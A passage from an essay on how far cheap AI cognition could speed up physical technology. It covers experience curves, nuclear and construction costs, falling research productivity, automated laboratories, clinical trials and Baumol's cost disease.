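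The cost of installing the modules has fallen more slowly. Modules are mass-produced, whereas many mounting systems are specific to one roof or field. A related study described by MIT found that better permitting, supply chain management and system design contributed only 10 to 15 percent of the total fall in solar system costs. These activities now make up a growing share of those costs. Much of this work is cognitive, so AI should help with it more directly than with glass or aluminum. But approval times still depend on permit offices, and installers still have to do the physical work on site.

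### Nuclear plants

The United States built more than a hundred nuclear plants, and their cost per unit of capacity rose over time. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimates a learning rate of −115 percent, which means that each time the country's cumulative capacity doubled, costs rose to about 2.15 times their previous level.

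An average over many reactor designs might hide savings within each one, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most often. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants with the same reactor can differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition. Official guidelines for new reactors assume instead that costs will fall by about 6 percent with each doubling.

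In a study of 61 cost categories for one common type of plant, indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The reasons recorded in a government database from the time include new safety rules, designs that changed during construction, and the rework that followed. An AI system might redraw the plans in an hour, but crews would still have to do the physical rework, such as tearing out concrete.

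Eash-Gates and colleagues looked more closely at the steel and concrete containment building that surrounds the reactor. From 1976 to 1987 its design stayed the same, but the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40 percent and the amount of concrete by half. After 1987, the building's cost rose mainly because a new design, which cools the reactor in an emergency without relying on operators, needed a steel shell five times as thick.

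Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about a third of the increase in the containment building's direct cost to measures that safety rules required. The true share could be higher, because the new design also had safety goals and frequent inspections may have hurt morale. The containment building makes up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost, so this estimate is at best a rough guide to how much regulation contributed to cost increases in the rest of the plant.

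Poor organization was another large cause. In interviews at American nuclear sites, workers reported being unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, worked in overcrowded areas, or had scheduling conflicts with other crews. This is the clearest shortage of cognitive work in the nuclear record. If better planning recovered half of the lost time, workers would get 2.5 times as much done per hour. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that better planning can prevent most delays, including those caused by inspections and missing parts.

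Even large improvements in on-site work might not return nuclear construction costs to their earlier level. Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled a scenario in which automation and better management speed up work on the containment building. The building's cost falls by 34 percent from the 2017 level but remains 30 percent higher than in 1976, mostly because the newer design uses much more material.

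The experience of other countries is disputed. *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024) cites an analysis showing that French plants became significantly more expensive per kilowatt over 20 years of expansion. But Eash-Gates and colleagues cite a study by Berthélemy and Rangel that found French costs fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model. Both findings can be true if each new model raised costs by more than repeating it lowered them.

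The record is more encouraging in South Korea, Japan and China, which have all built reactors faster than the global median since 1990. Quick construction usually goes with low cost, and one study found that Japanese costs were stable from 1980 to 2011. However, few independently audited cost figures exist for these countries, so outsiders often have to rely on figures from utilities and reactor suppliers. This makes it hard to say whether South Korea's reactors became cheaper with experience, or by how much.

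*Too cheap to meter?* (2026) cites historical learning rates for fission as a whole of 2 to 15 percent, depending on the country and reactor design, as well as negative ones. The physics of fission is the same everywhere, so rules, organization and design choices probably explain much of the variation. AI could help with organization and design, but governments would have to change the rules.

### Construction

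Nuclear plants are an extreme case of a wider problem in construction. Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, show that measured productivity in American construction has declined. According to Chicago Booth's *US Construction Has a Productivity Problem*, the decline has lasted about half a century and has slowed productivity growth in the whole economy. This matters for any forecast of rapid growth because factories, mines and data centers all have to be built.

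Some economists suspect that the decline is partly measurement error. Statisticians estimate real construction output by dividing spending by a price index. If a new house costs twice as much as an old one but is also much better, they should count part of the price difference as extra output. If they count all of it as inflation, builders look less productive than they are.

Goolsbee and Syverson tested this with measures of physical productivity in housing, which don't depend on a price index. These were also falling or, at best, stagnant, so they conclude that measurement error is probably not the only cause. Counting physical output can still miss better insulation or wiring, so productivity may have done somewhat better than they measured. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the amount of material American construction workers install per hour fell by about 14 percent over the decades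 they studied, though at nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast.

The causes of the decline in construction productivity are less clear than the decline itself. Goolsbee and Syverson report that construction firms have become less efficient at turning materials into buildings, so the problem is not limited to labor productivity. They also find that states with more productive construction industries did not gain a larger share of national construction, and if anything lost some. In many other industries, efficient producers take market share from inefficient ones, which is an important source of productivity growth.

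Goolsbee and Syverson think something may be obstructing this process in construction, but their state data do not identify the obstacle. Part of the obstacle may be physical, since a builder in Texas can't ship a finished office block to Boston. Local codes, licenses and permits may also make it hard for a good builder to expand into new places. Some of the waste may come from bad planning, as at the nuclear sites, and AI could reduce that directly. Nobody has measured how much of the decline each cause explains, so estimates of how far AI could speed up construction have little evidence behind them.

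## What cheap cognition can change in an experience curve

AI could make a machine cheaper in three ways. Engineers could use it to find a better design or to learn more from each machine they build, and factories automated with AI could build more machines. Each affects a different part of Wright's law, c(x) = c₀ · x^(−b), and the savings after a decade are very different.

### Three effects on one machine

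Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and has a learning rate of 20 percent. Its maker has built 10,000 so far, and cumulative production grows 30 percent a year. After ten years cumulative production will have grown 13.8-fold, or 3.8 doublings, and the machine will cost about $43,000. AI could change this in any of these ways:

- A one-time drop lowers c₀. Let a better design halve the cost immediately. Every later cost is then half what it would have been, but each doubling still saves only 20 percent.
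- A steeper slope raises b. Let the learning rate rise to 30 percent from now on.
- Faster production leaves c₀ and b alone and makes x grow faster. Let cumulative production double every year.

| Cost of the machine | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $92,000 | $43,000 | $18,000 |
| One-time halving | $46,000 | $21,000 | $9,000 |
| Learning rate of 30% | $87,000 | $26,000 | $7,000 |
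| Production doubles yearly | $80,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |

The steeper slope takes about 14 years to overtake the one-time halving. Faster production gives the lowest cost after ten years, but by then the maker must have built 10 million machines instead of 138,000. Faster production also helps only to the extent that production causes costs to fall. If half of the original decline came from outside progress that continues at its old pace, the machine will cost about $21,000 after ten years, the same as with the one-time halving.

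The effects can also reinforce one another, because cheaper machines sell in larger numbers. Suppose customers buy 1 percent more for each 1 percent fall in price, and demand otherwise grows as before. A learning rate of 30 percent then raises production growth from 30 to 44 percent a year, and the cost after ten years is $15,000 instead of $26,000.

Forethought estimates that three effects of AI could together produce a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output. AI could monitor workers through cameras and microphones and advise them in real time, which might make the average manual worker about twice as productive. Better planning might make the average firm three times as productive, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double the manual workforce.

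Only the gains from better workers and better planning would reduce the labor needed per machine. Multiplying them gives a factor of six, but this may count some of the gain twice, since productive firms tend to employ productive workers. If labor makes up 40 percent of a machine's cost, even a sixfold gain would cut the total by only a third.

### Research as a second factor

Wright's law leaves out research. The two-factor learning curve adds it:

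c = c₀ · x^(−b) · K^(−r)

Here K is cumulative research effort, and r measures how strongly research lowers cost. Suppose each doubling of production cuts costs by 10 percent, and so does each doubling of research. If an industry doubles both, its costs fall 19 percent. An analyst who looks only at production will report a learning rate of 19 percent, almost twice the true effect of production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns about this error, but notes that most analysts still use the one-factor curve because they lack the data for anything better.

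In this example, a thousandfold increase in cumulative research would cut costs by 65 percent even if production did not change. How this looks on an ordinary experience curve depends on the timing. A burst of research that soon returned to its usual pace would look like a one-time drop. If research kept growing faster than production, the curve would look steeper for as long as that lasted, because the exponent measured against production alone is

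b + r · (growth rate of K / growth rate of x)

If cumulative research grew fivefold a year while cumulative production grew 30 percent, the analyst would measure a learning rate of 53 percent, even though neither b nor r had changed.

The two-factor curve applies only to products already on the market. Before a product is launched, its costs can rise as developers discover what a working version requires, so the curve is a poor guide to technologies that AI has yet to invent.

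### Falling research productivity

Sustaining progress in most fields takes more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

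The 2017 version of the paper gives detailed figures for the American economy. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell 41-fold. It halved about every 13 years. To describe this pattern, Bloom and colleagues use the formula

growth rate of A = α · S · A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If growth is steady, technology grows at the growth rate of research effort divided by β.

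For the whole economy β is about 3. If research effort permanently doubles and then keeps growing at its old rate, technology at first improves twice as fast. The speedup fades as progress gets harder, and technology ends up about 26 percent ahead of where it would have been. A thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually bring technology to ten times the level it would otherwise have reached.

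Chips have a β of only 0.2, because their density grew 35 percent a year while research productivity fell 7 percent. Research productivity fell quickly for chips mainly because research effort grew so fast. Most estimates for crops are between 2.5 and 7, so crop yields become harder to improve much sooner.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to census records covering all American private firms with employees and found that patents per research dollar have risen since 1977. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth also stayed as strong as before. Something else seems to have slowed growth, and they name regulation and market structure among the possible causes. If so, automated research might produce plenty of ideas without raising output much.

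Patents cover only some ideas, and manufacturers' share of American breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s. The rise in patents may therefore reflect progress in software and services more than in physical technology.

### What automated research could add

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how much more research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into one decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse use Bloom and colleagues' formula but assume that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so a 100-fold increase in researchers counts as only about a 30-fold increase in effort.

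Under these assumptions, research effort has to jump about 21-fold at once to make progress ten times as fast. It then has to grow 40 percent a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years, for a total increase of about 600-fold. In what they call a conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which would bring more than 300 years of progress.

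Both results assume that research consists only of thinking. To include laboratories, equipment and physical labor, MacAskill and Moorhouse give cognitive work 70 percent of the weight in research and physical inputs 30 percent. If the physical inputs stay fixed, the required increase in cognitive work rises from 600-fold to roughly 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten-million-fold.

However, this calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and physical inputs, so enough thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold. Progress would at first be about 2.5 times as fast, and a tenfold speedup would require more laboratories. The conclusion therefore depends more on this elasticity than on the number of AI researchers.

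MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a formula in which each additional researcher adds less than the last, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. Under this formula, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. But the formula leaves out falling research productivity, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear" once they include it.

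They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. AI could choose the most informative experiments, reanalyze old data, and guide investment in new laboratories. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so it can be rapid even if some fields make no progress. This argument is weaker for physical technologies, because a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself make cement cheaper.

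Progress in one field can also speed up research in others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with such links. In the simulation, when AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth accelerates without limit within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough, but it is uncertain whether automation of physical work will.

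### How many doublings halve the cost

Bloom and colleagues' formula implies an experience curve for research, in which the level of technology, A, rises in proportion to cumulative research effort raised to the power 1/β. If β is 3, cumulative effort has to double three times for technology to improve twofold. Forethought uses such estimates alongside ordinary experience curves to judge how fast robots might get cheaper. The table adds the equivalent learning rates.

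| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Equivalent learning rate | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Production |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Production |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Production |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Production |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | 50% | Production |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Research |
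| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% | Research |

If robots build robots, halving the cost of a robot doubles the rate at which their number can grow. Forethought concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

The table mixes production with research, as Forethought acknowledges in a footnote. Forethought argues that research on robots will probably double each time the number of robots does, because more robots provide more data and more chances to experiment. This is reasonable, but the choice of measure makes a large difference. In Lafond and colleagues' data, transistor costs halved with about every 1.2 doublings of production, not every 0.2.

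Halving costs in one to five doublings of cumulative production takes a learning rate of 13 to 50 percent. Most of the technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied in detail fall in or close to this range, although wind turbines would need about 14 doublings. The wartime studies, which were meant to isolate the effect of production, found lower learning rates. At those rates, it would take about five doublings to halve labor hours, ten to halve contract prices, and 17 to halve the cost of a broad range of military products. Progress from outside production would add to these savings, and AI research might speed up that progress.

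The number of doublings may matter less than it seems. Suppose the robot population takes a year to double the first time, roughly Forethought's estimate, and then grows faster only because robots get cheaper. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would take.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for thousandfold growth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
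| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 17 | 8.4 years |
| Cost never falls | 10 years |

Even with no learning, robots would multiply a thousandfold in a decade. If the first doubling took five years instead of one, every duration in the table would be five times as long. The length of the first doubling therefore matters at least as much as the learning rate.

The weakest step in Forethought's estimate is from cheaper robots to faster growth. An expanding robot population also needs more factories, power plants and mines. Suppose robots make up half the total cost of expansion, and the other half never gets cheaper. When the price of robots halves, the total cost falls by 25 percent, so growth speeds up by a third instead of doubling. Even if robots became free, the growth rate would only double. Forethought mentions this caveat but does not include it in the estimate.

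But an industry that has made few units can double its cumulative production quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that manufacturers have built about 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Reaching a billion a year would take about 17 doublings of that total, roughly as many as solar panels have had since 1976. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a $100,000 robot would then cost about $2,500, unless its metals and motors alone cost more.

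### A steeper curve or a one-time gain

In the comments on Forethought's note, a reader argued that AI much more capable than people would need fewer doublings to halve costs, because it could learn faster and would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience. The reader therefore expected a permanently steeper curve.

One of the note's authors replied that such an AI might learn ten times as much from every robot, but would then learn ten times as much from the next doubling too. In the formula, multiplying experience by ten gives

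c₀ · (10x)^(−b) = 10^(−b) · c₀ · x^(−b)

The exponent stays the same, and cost drops once by a factor of 10^b. At a 20 percent learning rate, this is a 52 percent drop, close to the one-time halving in the earlier example.

One objection to a steeper curve is that it requires AI's advantage over people to keep growing, and it is unclear why it would. Suppose people have a learning rate of 20 percent and AI has one of 30 percent. After AI's cumulative output has doubled ten times, people would need to have made 63 times as many units as AI to reach the same cost. After 20 doublings, they would need about 4,000 times as many.

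The reader had earlier asked what would happen if ten-year-olds ran a robot company, and the author had suggested that they might never get the price below some very high level. The reader replied that a more capable company's advantage over them would then keep growing. The reader also argued that very large advantages already exist. For example, modern engineers can calculate a rope bridge's strength and build it correctly the first time, while an ancient society might have needed a thousand failed attempts.

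The author accepted much of this. Experience curves may flatten as a product nears the limits of its current technology, and then only research into a new approach can lower costs further. People might reach such a plateau while AI continued along the original curve. The author also acknowledged that AI might discover better ways to organize research, as people did when they developed the scientific method. This could produce a gain equivalent to 10,000 times as much experience, either all at once or gradually enough to look like a steeper curve.

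Neither side had data to settle the question. The reader predicted that some car companies would turn out to have steeper curves than others, but the author replied that different starting points could temporarily cause such differences.

The theories behind experience curves mostly suggest that AI would bring a one-time gain rather than a steeper slope. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the slope depends on how many components each change affects and how hard each component is to improve. An AI that made ten times as many attempts per unit would get further down the same curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) links power-law learning to an environment with many kinds of rare situations, each of which the learner has to master. If that explains experience curves in industry, the slope depends largely on the task.

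But AI could also redesign the product. If each change then affected two components instead of three, the learning rate in McNerney and colleagues' model, with γ equal to one, would rise from 21 to 29 percent for as long as the new design lasted. A permanently steeper slope is therefore most plausible where AI can simplify the product.

Over the first few doublings, the two views can be hard to tell apart. Suppose AI learns ten times as much as people from each new unit but gains nothing extra from units already built. With an underlying learning rate of 20 percent, the first doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 54 percent, the second by 28 percent and the third by 23 percent. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first doubling would greatly overestimate later savings.

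### Learning from simulation

Some learning may not require physical production. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that robot makers could get more of their experience from simulation, so costs would fall faster than production alone would predict. They also expect high-quality simulations to replace many physical experiments in materials science, biochemistry and other fields.

Suppose a company has built 10,000 robots and runs 10 million simulated trials, each providing 1 percent as much experience as building a real robot. The trials add as much experience as building 100,000 robots, so the company's total experience grows 11-fold. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the cost per robot falls by 54 percent before the company builds another one.

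The 1 percent figure is an illustration, and the true value probably varies widely. A simulator can test millions of ways to grip a part if its model of friction is accurate. It is much less useful for finding an unknown defect in a supplier's steel, because its builders have to know about a problem before they can include it. Engineers also learn less from each additional trial on the same model, and they need measurements from real machines to correct it.

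Simulation also cannot replace the savings from large-scale production. In Kavlak and colleagues' study of solar modules, these were about three times as large as the savings from learning by doing. A solar company could use simulation to design a larger factory and avoid some early mistakes, but it would still have to build the factory to get the savings from scale.

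## Experiments that need physical time

Engineers still have to test most new materials, drugs and machines physically, because simulations are rarely accurate enough to rely on alone. A ceramic may need a day in the furnace, cells may take weeks to grow, and a bearing has to wear before anyone can see how it fails. AI can reduce the time spent thinking between these steps, but better models don't make cells grow faster.

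### The arithmetic of a cycle

Development usually repeats a cycle of design, building, testing and analysis. Suppose one cycle for a new battery material takes ten weeks: two for design, three for making samples, three for testing them and two for analyzing the results. If AI makes design and analysis instant, the cycle still takes six weeks. The team can then complete about 1.67 times as many cycles a year, and better AI can't raise that figure unless building or testing gets faster.

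More generally, if the physical steps take a share p of the cycle and AI does the rest s times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

In the example, AI that works ten times as fast as the team speeds up the cycle 1.56-fold, and AI that works a thousand times as fast speeds it up only about 1.67-fold.

This limits how much each cycle can be shortened, but a project also takes less time if it needs fewer cycles. AI may choose more informative experiments, a laboratory can test many samples at once, and simulation can rule out bad designs before anyone makes them. Suppose the battery project would have taken twelve cycles. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the reductions in the number of cycles are assumptions.

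| Change | Cycles | Weeks per cycle | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Instant design and analysis | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Better choice of experiments, more tests in parallel | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Simulation replaces half of the remaining cycles | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The project is now ten times as fast, although building and testing a sample still takes as long as before. It can't become more than 20 times as fast, because even a single cycle takes six weeks. A laboratory that tests twelve samples at once needs more equipment and usually learns less than it would from twelve tests in sequence, because it can't use the result of the first to choose the twelfth.

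### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this software has to be more reliable than a chatbot, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

One such laboratory is a version of the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, that works inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to look for solid materials that conduct lithium ions well enough for batteries. The lab made 352 samples in 53 days at the end of 2025, and AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 designed 263 of them.

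The robots need about 76 minutes per sample to dispense and mix the powders, grind the product and prepare it for X-ray measurement. Heating takes 21 hours on average, so making all the other steps instant would cut the preparation time for a single sample by only 6 percent.

The laboratory compensates for this by running two furnaces that hold up to six samples each, which allows about 14 samples a day. It averaged about seven, possibly because samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating, or because people had to seal each one by hand for the X-ray measurement. More furnaces would raise the number of samples per day, but the agents would still have to wait 21 hours to learn from any sample. In 53 days, they could have completed at most about 60 rounds of heating in sequence.

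One of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed (1.33 percent) met the targets for conductivity and purity, compared with four of the last 75 (5.33 percent). This suggests that the agents improved with experience, but the difference could easily be chance. One of the best results is more informative, because the agents reached it by noticing that an earlier sample had not fully reacted at 450 °C and raising the temperature in steps to 550 °C. Together with a slight change in composition, this roughly tripled the conductivity.

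*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab works through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Heating a sample in a furnace takes as long for a robot as for a student, so most of that gain presumably comes from handling more samples and working through the night. People still have to clear jammed racks and check the results. The laboratory's best-known paper, from 2023, needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether its materials were new.

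Physical time mattered much less in a protein project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 designed recipes for making a fluorescent protein in an extract of broken-open bacteria. Ginkgo's robots tested 36,000 recipes in six months, mostly over six rounds of design. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the best published result.

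The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours. If all the samples in a round had incubated together, six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation, less than 3 percent of the project. Much of the other work was practical, such as when Ginkgo's staff reformulated chemicals that the robots could not dispense accurately and bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested. Delays like these can shrink with experience, and the last three rounds took only two months.

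GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving. Before the largest improvement, the staff switched to a different DNA design and found a better way to prepare the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper with the best earlier result. When they tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, only six formed in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and found that algorithms for choosing experiments typically reached a given result with a sixth as many experiments as the alternative. The reduction ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. The alternative was usually random choice, which is easy to beat. Researchers physically ran both sets of experiments in only seven of the 33 comparisons, and the others used old data or computer models.

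Human experts are harder for algorithms to beat. In one study in the review, the algorithm needed ten trials to find the best temperature for making a material, while experts needed 13 or 14. In another, 50 chemists tried to improve the yield of a reaction that depended on ten variables. They did better than the algorithm over the first five experiments but fell behind by the fifteenth, and none of them found the best conditions, which the algorithm found within 50 experiments. Algorithms' advantage seems to grow with the number of variables. When researchers replayed old data on battery life, which is slow to measure, algorithms needed only a half to a fifth as many tests as random choice.

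These studies mostly tested algorithms with no knowledge of chemistry. Language models might do better because they can also draw on the scientific literature, but the evidence is still limited. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents took 18 experiments to find a narrow temperature range, 650 to 690 °C, that worked well for growing a crystalline film. The agents included conditions they predicted would fail, to test their explanations.

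In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to find the best of 28 chemical mixtures by choosing which to measure next. It reached the best one at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order. But this test replayed old data, with all 28 mixtures already prepared, so the agent saved only measuring time. In the real laboratory, it also saved waiting time. During one stretch of more than eight hours without a message from a researcher, it submitted 13 samples and analyzed 16 results.

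AI can also make simulation easier to use. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish. This saves expert labor, but the number of physical tests it saves depends on how accurate the simulations are.

### Drug discovery and clinical trials

AI can speed up the discovery stage of drug development much more easily than clinical trials. In discovery, researchers look for a molecule that might treat a disease and test it in cells and animals. In clinical trials, doctors give it to people, usually starting with small safety studies and ending with large comparisons against a placebo or an existing treatment.

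Suppose discovering a drug takes four years, and trials and approval take another eight. If AI makes discovery instant, the drug reaches patients after eight years instead of twelve, so development is 1.5 times as fast. Choosing better molecules could matter more. If one candidate in five succeeds in trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials yields twice as many drugs, although no trial gets shorter.

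Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects trials and approvals to become the bottleneck for new drugs. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that AI would greatly speed up drug discovery and that "the pipeline will get jammed up". He wants regulators to reform the approval process before that happens.

Part of the delay is bureaucratic, but Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support him. Consider a trial that compares death rates in two equal groups of patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance, it has to continue until about

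31 / (ln h)²

patients have died, where h is the death rate with the new drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth requires about 630 deaths. A drug that halves it requires about 65. If 100 patients in the trial die each year, the weaker drug needs more than six years of data and the stronger one about eight months.

If AI finds much more effective drugs, trials could become much shorter under the same statistical standards. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which were approved in nine months, and he thinks a drug that works very well could take about a year from start to finish. The vaccines were a favorable case because infections were so common that the trials gathered evidence quickly. A trial of a drug that prevents a rare or slow disease needs more time or more participants.

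Adding more volunteers to a trial also can't reveal a side effect that takes five years to appear. Drugs against aging have the same problem because their benefit takes decades to show. Amodei suggests using a reliable biological marker of aging, which would show earlier whether a drug works. But researchers would first have to establish that changes in the marker predict longer life.

### Robots learning from the real world

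A language model can learn from text that people have already written, but few people have recorded the forces and movements involved in folding laundry or fitting a pipe. Robot makers have to collect much of this data themselves, often by having people guide robots through the task, which takes an hour of robot time for each hour of data.

More robots can collect experience faster. Suppose a company wants ten million hours of experience and runs each robot 20 hours a day. This would take almost 14 years with 100 robots, but 50 days with 10,000. However, 10,000 robots is a tenth of MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 figure for all humanoid robots ever built, so the speed of learning depends partly on how fast factories can make robots.

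The robots also need to work in different places. Ten thousand robots doing the same job in identical warehouses will mostly record the same events. Homes and building sites vary much more, and a company usually needs the owner's permission to put a robot in one.

Safety testing takes time even after a robot has learned its task. If a robot works for n hours without a serious accident, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true accident rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that the robot has fewer than one serious accident per 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without one. One robot would need more than three years to do this, while 1,000 robots could do it in 30 hours. But if AI rewrites the control software every day, even 1,000 robots couldn't fully test each version before the next one replaced it.

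Wear tests are harder to speed up by adding machines. A thousand robots that each run for 30 hours will not show what happens to a gearbox after 10,000 hours, which takes about 14 months of running one robot without a break. Engineers can shorten the test with heavier loads, but then they need to know how wear depends on load, and they learn that from earlier long tests. Simulations of wear also rely on data from those tests.

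### How far intelligence can replace experiments

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays fixed, as economists do for an extra worker or machine. More intelligence is of little use to a project that is waiting for something else, just as more pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. The limits he lists include the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems that nobody can predict, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics.

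Amodei still guesses that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. His main reason is that scientists could often have made discoveries much earlier. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

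Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, although both could mean a hundredfold speed-up. A single year leaves too little time for experiments that have to follow one another, however many laboratories work in parallel. The six-week minimum in the battery example is the same kind of limit.

Others expect superintelligent systems to need far fewer experiments. The reader of Forethought's note used the rope bridge example to argue for this. On this view, people need so many experiments today mostly because they choose them poorly and learn little from each one.

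One test provides a limited amount of information. A test with two equally likely results rules out, on average, no more than half of the possibilities. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore need about ten such tests to find the right one among 1,000 equally plausible explanations. A more detailed measurement can rule out more explanations at once, while a noisy one has to be repeated. But a superintelligent system might be able to use existing data to rule out some explanations before testing. If it narrowed the 1,000 to eight, it would need only three tests.

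So the disagreement is largely about how much can be inferred from existing data. For CRISPR, a lot could be inferred, and better thinking could have saved decades. The rope bridge is similar, because engineers already have good theories of strength and data on materials. In particle physics, Amodei thinks the data are too limited to choose between existing theories, so even a superintelligent system might need a larger accelerator. New battery materials probably fall in between. In the A-Lab's search, small changes in composition or heating often changed the conductivity a lot, which makes results hard to predict from earlier samples.

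The limits can also loosen over time. Amodei expects AI to invent faster ways of experimenting, such as cell cultures that replace tests on live animals. This is plausible, but researchers would have to check each new method against the old one before trusting it, and those checks also take physical time.

### Physical and digital research since 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, predicts that physical research will probably advance proportionally less than digital research by 2030. It forecasts the largest gains in fields such as software and mathematics, where researchers rarely have to wait for experiments.

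So far this looks right. The report may even have been too cautious about digital work. It cited proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which AI had not yet improved much, and AI systems have since proved many such theorems. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where people can often check ideas without touching the physical world, and biology, where progress depends on laboratory work that takes time and money.

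Physical research has also sped up, but there is no common unit for comparing its progress with that of AI. A 40 percent fall in the cost of a protein recipe is large compared with the median fall of about 6 percent a year that Farmer and Lafond found across 66 technologies. But the 40 percent figure measures the cost of ingredients in small test tubes, not the price of a product on the market, and the experiments took hours rather than years.

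Epoch AI also predicts that the drugs approved through clinical trials by 2030 are already in development, and that under current rules AI's contributions are unlikely to have led to approved products by then. It is too early to check these predictions. A molecule that AI discovers at the end of 2026 has four years to get through trials and approval. That is enough time for a very effective drug if Amodei's one-year path becomes available, but it is half the time that trials and approval took in the earlier example.

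## How slow sectors hold back the whole economy

A slow clinical trial delays one drug, but whether slow activities hold back the whole economy depends on how well people and firms can do without them. In the classic argument, published in 1967, the economist William Baumol divided the economy into a sector where productivity (output per worker) grows steadily and one where it hardly grows. His examples of the slow sector included a half-hour horn quintet, which takes a total of two and a half hours of work from its five players, however fast technology improves elsewhere.

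Wages in the two sectors can't differ much, because workers would leave the one that paid less. When rising productivity pushes up factory wages, orchestras have to pay more too, even though their musicians produce no more than before. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to factory goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

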